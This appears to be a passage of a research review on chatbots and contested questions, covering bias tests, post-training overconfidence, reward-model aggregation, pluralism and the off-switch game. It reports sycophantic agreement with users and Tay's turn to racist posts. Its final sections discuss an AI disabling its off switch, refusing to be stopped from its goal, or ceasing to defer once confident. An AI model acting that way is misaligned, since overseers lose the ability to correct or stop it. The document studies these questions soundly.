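Anthropic used one of its own models to grade its models for even-handedness, but when GPT-5 was the grader, its judgements matched 92% of the time. Human graders agreed with one another only 85% of the time in a similar exercise. The comparison between companies is rougher, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions that a developer adds before each conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one.

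OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), published a month earlier, comes closer to testing whether models give a single verdict or leave out other views. It used about 500 prompts, ranging from neutral to emotionally charged, on 100 topics. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias. The test penalised models for presenting political opinions as their own and for covering only one side where several views were legitimate. Those two faults and amplifying the user's charged language were the three most common. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

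OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show any sign of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is weak evidence of how often political responses are biased. If one response in a thousand were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study by Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Prompting could make many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the neutral answers.

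Neutrality and coverage may conflict, because a bland centrist answer can seem unbiased while omitting most views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted, but the correlation was −0.41 across only seven models, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Hedging and agreeing with the user

Models can also fail by avoiding a verdict. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9% of requests, compared with 5% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Refusal rates don't count evasive answers, in which a model writes something neutral without doing what the user asked. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as grader, sometimes rated such answers as even-handed. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, so its score of 66% depends partly on how the grader treats evasive answers.

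Other answers change with the person asking. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that the main failure of current chatbots on contested questions is agreement with the user, not a lack of variety. Suppose 60% of users hint that they favour independence, and the chatbot tells them to respect the mother's wish. The other 40% hint that they favour safety, and it tells them to press for the move. The chatbot's answers match public opinion exactly, yet every user hears only their own view. Tests that use neutral prompts would miss this.

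In a small experiment (198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o), Vishwarupe and colleagues found that both models shifted towards the user's view and seldom gave good reasons for changing position. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* breaks people's written opinions into separate claims and counts how many appear in a model's answer. It found that models covered fewer of the claims once the user had revealed a belief.

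This behaviour is more directly connected to reward models than a fixed verdict is. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that both human raters and the preference models trained on their choices sometimes prefer well-written agreement to a correct objection. They also cite a proof by Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) that a reward model trained on such choices makes a policy agree with users more than it did before training.

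### Confidence before and after post-training

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions from the same developers. In one test, the models received some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. The calibration errors below compare the models' probabilities with people's actual answers.

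| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | Calibration error, pretrained | Calibration error, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.1% | 40.4% | 1.5 points | 22.3 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.1% | 40.6% | 2.0 points | 19.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6% | 39.4% | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |

Post-training hardly changed how often Gemma and Qwen were right, but it made their probabilities much less reliable. If Gemma's calibration error were all overconfidence, its average confidence would be about 63%, though it was right only 40% of the time. Post-training barely worsened Llama's calibration on this test and improved it on the other four datasets, so post-training does not inevitably cause heavy overconfidence.

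Ordinary users never see these internal probabilities. A model could assign 95% to one survey answer and still write that people differ on the question.

### Is post-training responsible?

Researchers suspected early on that post-training affects how models answer contested questions. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that fine-tuned models leaned left in their political opinions, as Jo (2026) notes in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*. Sorensen and colleagues made a broader comparison, asking their three pairs of models questions with a known correct distribution of answers. They then measured the distance between that distribution and the model's probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match.

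| Questions | Gemma, before and after | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOQA, international opinion surveys | 0.094, 0.270 | 0.088, 0.274 | 0.108, 0.163 |
| Habermas, opinions on a seven-option scale | 0.147, 0.436 | 0.127, 0.434 | 0.155, 0.242 |
| Urn, random draws | 0.071, 0.185 | 0.059, 0.198 | 0.124, 0.086 |

Across seven datasets and three model families, the post-trained version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was Llama on the urn questions, although the paper's text claims that the result held on all tasks. The pretrained models gave only about half of their probability to valid answers, and the researchers discarded the rest before comparing the distributions. Pretrained models therefore usually reflect the division of opinion more accurately, but they often fail to give a valid answer.

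Gemma's and Qwen's distances roughly tripled even on the urn questions. Annotators have no stake in which colour comes out of an urn, so there was no disagreement among them for a reward model to lose. Something in the two models' post-training concentrates probability on one answer whether or not the question involves values.

### Other possible causes

Supervised examples can narrow a model's answers without any reward model. Sorensen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models on about 3,900 sequences from tasks that test knowledge and ability, and the average distance rose from 0.083 to 0.111. The same amount of training on tasks with many valid answers raised it to 0.086. The developers' full post-training raised it to 0.228, so the short run on knowledge and ability tasks reproduced about a fifth of that increase. A commercial model goes through far more supervised training, which could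 have a larger effect.

Training on supervised examples can also reverse the narrowing. When Sorensen and colleagues further trained the post-trained models on 38,800 sequences with varied answers, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.069. Jo found something similar using a much smaller model, Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, and questions from US opinion surveys. Training on the share of people who chose each answer reduced the distance on new questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Temperature scaling alone, with the same setting for every question, reduced it to 0.17. Part of the original error therefore came from how concentrated the answers were, and part from favouring the wrong ones. The retraining had side effects, and a version trained on quiz-show answers lost much of its creative ability.

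Some of the answers that models share probably come from their pretraining text. Models from different companies learn from overlapping text, and *Artificial Hivemind* suggests that shared data and text written by other models may explain why their outputs are similar, though it tests neither explanation. The pretrained models' answers also differed from public opinion before post-training.

Developers also write rules for how their models should handle contested subjects. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude with reinforcement learning that rewards responses for matching written character traits, some of which concern political balance. This reward is based on the written traits, not on annotators' preferences between answers. A balanced or firm answer may therefore reflect a deliberate decision by the developer. System prompts can have a similar effect, and Anthropic reports that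 they substantially change Claude's political answers.

The settings that control how a model picks words also matter. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini's average gap was 25 points at the normal temperature and 34 at a temperature of zero, where a model nearly always picks the most likely word. Many systems also discard unlikely words before choosing. *Artificial Hivemind* kept the smallest set of words whose probabilities added up to at least 90%. If a model gives "acceptable" a 95% chance and "unacceptable" 5%, that rule removes "unacceptable".

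The format of a question can make a model look more decided than it would be in conversation. A model that must answer in one word cannot give the balanced answer it might otherwise have written. OpenAI also criticises multiple-choice political tests for covering only a small part of real use.

### How much comes from the reward model?

Post-training combines supervised examples, a reward model, a training algorithm and often written rules, so comparing a model before and after post-training measures their combined effect. For Gemma and Qwen, the distance from public opinion on the international survey questions roughly tripled, so it is reasonable to attribute most of that mismatch to post-training as a whole. The effect on Llama was much smaller. None of these results isolates the reward model's share.

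Experiments that change one component at a time offer some guidance. Leng and colleagues' results from retraining a reward model are good evidence that a reward model can make a policy sound too sure. But their test questions had correct answers, so the results do not show that the reward model also makes a policy take sides on contested questions. Slocum and colleagues got more varied answers by changing only the penalty, so how strongly the policy is optimised matters as well as the annotators' preferences.

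Extending the earlier care-home calculation to majority labels suggests whether the labels or the optimisation matters more. With a 60–40 split, majority labels from five-person panels widen the margin from 0.405 to about 0.77. If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, the trained policy writes A this often:

| Weight of the penalty, β | Reward model trained on all votes | Reward model trained on majority labels |
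|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 99.95% |

At a typical penalty of 0.1, correcting the reward model's exaggerated margin hardly changes how one-sided the policy is. The reward model still determines which response the policy favors, so if its errors reversed the sign of the margin, the policy would recommend the care home almost every time instead.

A developer could check this on a real model by training two policies with the same starting point, prompts and settings, one against a reward model fitted to majority labels and the other against a reward model fitted to every vote. Asking both policies the same contested questions a hundred times each would show how much the labels matter. The calculation predicts a small difference at the usual penalties and a larger one when the penalty is strong.

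## What should a model do where people disagree?

Suppose a reward model correctly predicts that 60% of people prefer the advice to respect the mother's wish. The developer still has to decide what the chatbot should write. It could follow the majority, aim for the highest average satisfaction, protect whoever would be least satisfied, set out the range of views, give each answer as often as people prefer it, adapt to the user, ask a question first, or decline. Most of these options need information that a single score doesn't contain.

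### One request, eight rules

Suppose people fall into two groups, and a point on a 0-to-10 scale means the same to everyone. The groups would rate three pieces of advice as follows.

| Advice | Independence first (60%) | Safety first (40%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: respect her wish | 7 | 1 | 4.6 | 1 |
| B: press for the move | 4 | 10 | 6.4 | 4 |
| C: suggest a trial stay | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |

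A wins 60% of the votes against either alternative. Majority voting ranks the options A, C, B, while ranking by average satisfaction gives B, C, A. C is best if each option is judged by the satisfaction of whichever group likes it less. An ordinary reward model fitted to these votes would favour A, which also has the highest Borda count.

| Rule | What the chatbot writes | What the developer needs to know |
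|---|---|---|
| Follow the majority | A | Which response wins the votes |
| Maximise average satisfaction | B | How much each person cares, on a common scale |
| Protect the worst-off group | C | Who is in each group, and ratings with a common zero point |
| Set out the range of views | The cases for A, B and C | Which views exist and which are reasonable |
| Answer in proportion | A in 60% of conversations, B in 40% | Each answer's share of support in a chosen population |
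| Adapt to the user | A or B, depending on the user | What this user values |
| Ask first | A question, then A or B | Which facts or values would change the advice |
| Decline | No advice | That the question is contested |

If the chatbot asks the daughter which consideration matters more to her and advises accordingly, the average rating in this example is 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 10, or 8.2. Always giving B averages 6.4, and answering in proportion averages 5.3. Asking is therefore worthwhile unless the question itself lowers users' satisfaction by more than 1.8 points. But these ratings come from people who might ask for the advice, so they leave out the view of the mother, who has to live with the result.

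### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) defined three ways a model can respond where people disagree in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Overton pluralism means setting out every reasonable view. Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified perspective, such as a moral theory, a culture or one user's values. Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would.

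Overton pluralism requires a developer to know which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from varied backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant share of people would agree with it. They suggest surveying people, grouping similar replies, and polling again to find which groups of replies enough people consider reasonable. The developer has to choose how many people are enough.

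RLHF can reward this kind of answer. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports an argument that existing training suits Overton pluralism, because long chatbot answers usually include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes using RLHF to train one small model to write several perspectives itself. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, used a set of models for different communities and another model to merge their answers. In the care-home example, annotators would need to see a response that sets out both cases, because comparing two one-sided recommendations can't train a reward model to score coverage higher.

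Distributional pluralism has practical problems besides giving individual users one-sided advice at random. Sorensen and colleagues point out that many open-ended questions have no data on how often people would give each answer, and that it isn't clear which population a general chatbot should match.

Steerable pluralism avoids the need for one answer, but a broad description of a group can stereotype its members. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* identifies a combination that researchers have neglected, steering a model to a particular group and setting out the range of views within it. For example, a chatbot could tell a religious user how people of the same faith disagree about caring for parents.

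Adapting to a user can also turn into agreeing with them. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three habits to prevent this: marking a view as one of several, pointing out when a user's view conflicts with other reasonable ones, and changing position only in response to reasons. The third habit is hard to teach with an ordinary reward model, because annotators judge single responses and a user who has just objected will often prefer the response that gives in.

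### The case for social choice

If developers don't choose a voting rule, their loss function determines one by default. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

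| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each option wins under a different well-known voting rule. The Borda count, with two points for a first place and one for a second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20. Instant runoff removes C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs compares the options two at a time. A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. These majorities form a cycle, so the rule drops the narrowest, A's win over B, and B wins.

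Conitzer and colleagues also warn that near-copies, which are common among a chatbot's responses, can distort the Borda count. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, and the developer adds a slightly worse version of B to the comparisons. A wins 60% of votes against each alternative, so its Borda count is 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against its copy, so its Borda count is 70%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of votes on all three pairs would score B highest, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

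One proposal is to have several people rank the responses to each prompt, then combine their rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. Alternatively, a developer could predict how each member of a representative sample would rate a response and combine the predicted ratings. A rule that picks several winners could select three responses for the chatbot to merge into one answer, to show the range of views.

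People can criticise and change a stated rule for combining preferences, while few will notice one hidden in a loss function. This is a reason to state the rule even though social choice theory doesn't establish which rule is right. Arrow's theorem, the field's most famous result, shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of reasonable conditions, except making one person a dictator.

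### Which disagreement should count?

Before combining people's preferences, a developer has to decide which ones to include. Suppose half of the people who prefer B wrongly believe that a fall at 84 nearly always leads to another within weeks. If correcting them would change their minds, the split would be 80–20 instead of 60–40. A developer who counts their original preferences is acting on views they would give up if they knew the facts.

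It is hard to decide which beliefs are errors. Sorensen and colleagues define an answer as correct if people overwhelmingly agree on it, so a mistake that nearly everyone shares would count as fact. Conitzer and colleagues cite research suggesting that votes from varied groups give more accurate answers to factual questions. This is a reason to keep dissenting votes, but the benefit appears only if people's mistakes don't all lean in the same direction. For the care-home request, the chatbot can state the facts about falls and leave the remaining disagreement open. To learn how much disagreement would remain, the developer needs people's reasons as well as their votes.

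Acting on some views would harm other people. A few annotators might want the chatbot to tell the daughter to trick her mother into moving, and a model that answered in proportion to opinion would sometimes do so. The case for excluding that advice is that the mother would bear the harm without having had a say. But both sides of the main dispute can claim to be preventing harm, because a forced move takes away the mother's freedom and staying at home may lead to another fall. A broad rule against harmful views could therefore exclude one side, and whoever wrote the rule would have settled the dispute. A narrower rule against advising deception would exclude the trick but still let the model recommend either moving or staying.

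The majority can also change depending on who is counted. If 60% of all adults prefer A but only 45% of people caring for a parent do, the developer has to choose which group's majority to follow. Counting only users has some appeal because they receive the advice, and people with no stake in it couldn't outvote them. Conitzer and colleagues instead start with everyone the system affects, including small children, who might need someone to speak for them. On that view, the mother should count even if she has never used a chatbot.

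A model that learns from whoever gives feedback also favours the most active users. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who wrote to it. Pranksters sent it large numbers of extreme messages, and within 24 hours Tay was posting racist comments.

Presenting every view can create false balance, making a poorly supported claim look equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, but note that current models struggle to do this. On questions of value, popularity is a poor guide to how seriously to take a view, since a moral position isn't wrong just because only 5% of people hold it. A chatbot could give the strength of the evidence for factual claims and the share of people who hold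 each moral view. But it would need good estimates of those shares, which even the best judge in Li and colleagues' tests could not provide.

### Developers' written rules

OpenAI has instructed its models to take an objective point of view by default since it published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. On topics with several perspectives, they should describe the significant ones fairly, without treating fringe opinions as equals. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude should offer balanced information on contested political questions and by default not volunteer opinions on the most divisive ones. This reticence applies mainly where people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so.

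Both companies have therefore chosen something close to Overton pluralism on politics, rather than following the majority. It is less clear how the rules apply to a daughter who asks for personal advice, because her question divides people but isn't a political controversy.

Both companies have also asked the public for input. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in several countries, compared their views with its Model Spec and changed some passages. Conitzer and colleagues consider the 2023 exercise more principled than the informal way researchers put together Claude's first constitution. But somebody still has to decide who takes part, how to combine their views and which results to adopt.

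A written rule can replace a reward model that detects disagreement only if something else identifies the questions the rule covers. A list of topics would be enough for abortion or gun control. The care-home request probably wouldn't be on such a list, so a model would have to recognise it as contested from general knowledge. A developer could avoid having to identify contested questions by making the chatbot set out several views on every question involving values, but users would then get hedged answers even where nearly everyone agrees.

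Developers can also use written principles to train a reward model. Conitzer and colleagues describe how this works in Anthropic's original constitutional AI method. A language model reads two responses and some of the principles, and its probability of choosing each response becomes a training label for the reward model. If the principle is to respect people's freedom, the language model might choose response A with 95% probability. That figure measures how confidently the language model applied the principle, and the reward model would learn from it even if 40% of people preferred B. If another principle is to protect people from injury, somebody also has to decide how to weigh the two.

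### A reason to let people decide

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) make a more general case for asking first. They argue that a machine that aims to serve a person's preferences but is unsure what they are has a reason to let her stop it. In their game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it.

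Suppose an AI agent that manages the daughter's affairs could cancel her mother's place on a care-home waiting list. Cancelling is worth 1 to the daughter if she puts independence first and −1 if she puts safety first, and the agent assigns a 60% chance to her putting independence first. Cancelling without asking has an expected value of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking the daughter first has an expected value of 0.6, because she will allow the cancellation only if she puts independence first.

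Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is better when the robot thinks the action could be good or bad for her.

People make mistakes, which weakens the argument. If the agent is right with probability $p$ and the daughter makes the wrong choice with probability $e$, asking is worth $p - e$ and cancelling at once is worth $2p - 1$. The agent should therefore ask only if

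$$e < 1 - p$$

that is, if she is less likely to be wrong than it is. At 60% confidence, it should ask her unless she is wrong at least 40% of the time. At 95% confidence, an error rate of 5% is enough to make it go ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people seldom make costly mistakes, and find the same trade-off. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

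Making the agent as unsure as possible isn't a solution, because it would then have little idea what to propose. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) connect this argument to learned preferences in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In 1,000 simulations, a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. It never deferred to the person when it used only a single best estimate of their utility, as an ordinary neural network would, but it sometimes did when it also represented its uncertainty. An agent that treated a standard reward model's scores as the truth would likewise have no reason to ask, even on a contested question.

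*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot can do better by not deferring, even to a rational human, if the robot and the human each know something the other doesn't. In one example, only the user knows which operating system her computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version a piece of code will work on, so she may stop code that would have worked. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) finds that a robot obeys too little if its model of a person's preferences leaves out something she cares about. Reward models that don't receive hidden context leave out this kind of information.

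### Does deference fade as the system learns?

An agent that keeps learning will become less uncertain, and its reason to defer will weaken. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of their game, in which the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from whether she switches it off. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself.

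*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a dispute over this problem, which MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised as an objection to the approach of CHAI, Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley. In the article's example, an AI is sure that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. It might let people correct it about the colour, but it would have no reason to let them stop it from making paperclips.

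Defenders reply that if the system starts with the right set of possibilities and updates properly on evidence, it will stop deferring only once it has learned what people want. Critics answer that nobody knows how to guarantee the right starting set, and that the off switch was supposed to protect people if designers got that set wrong. The defence is more convincing for systems that still have a lot to learn.

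An agent that treats disagreement as noise stops deferring much too early. Suppose it has 100 votes from other people, 60 of them for independence, and assumes that everyone shares one underlying preference. Those votes make it about 98% likely that most people favour independence, so the agent is 98% confident that the daughter does too. It will then ask her only if she is wrong less than 2% of the time. After 1,000 votes with the same split, it would be almost certain and would never ask. But if people really differ, and the agent knows nothing else about her, there is still a 40% chance that she puts safety first.

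An agent that modelled differences between people would keep that 40% doubt no matter how many strangers' votes it received, so it would still have a good reason to ask her. Her answer could remove the doubt, which is harmless if her preferences are the only ones that matter.

### To whom should it defer?

The mother's preferences matter too. Fickinger and colleagues extend the argument to several people and note that no system can match all of their preferences if they conflict. The system needs a rule for combining them, such as maximizing the total benefit or the benefit to whoever is worst off, so someone still has to choose among the rules at the start of this section.

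People also have a reason to mislead a system that serves more than one of them. A single user shares a goal with the agent and does best by being honest, but when the agent serves both mother and daughter, the daughter might exaggerate the danger and the mother might hide a fall. Fickinger and colleagues show that people have less reason to mislead the system if it learns from choices that have consequences for the people making them. With three voters, three options and a simple vote, voters could gain by misreporting in a third of possible cases. This fell to a ninth if they cared as much about the direct consequences of their own choice as about the final result. The mother's decision to install a stair rail at her own expense may therefore be better evidence than what she tells the agent. Paid annotators rarely face consequences from the advice they choose.

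One person can have the same conflict, since the daughter may value both her mother's freedom and safety. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a human with several competing goals and find that when one option is better on every goal, the results are much the same as before. When one option is better for freedom and the other for safety, their robot has no basis for choosing.

The off-switch argument doesn't settle whom the agent should ask about the waiting list either. The agent would have a reason to wait for a decision from the mother or the daughter, whichever of them it served, and the two might give opposite instructions.
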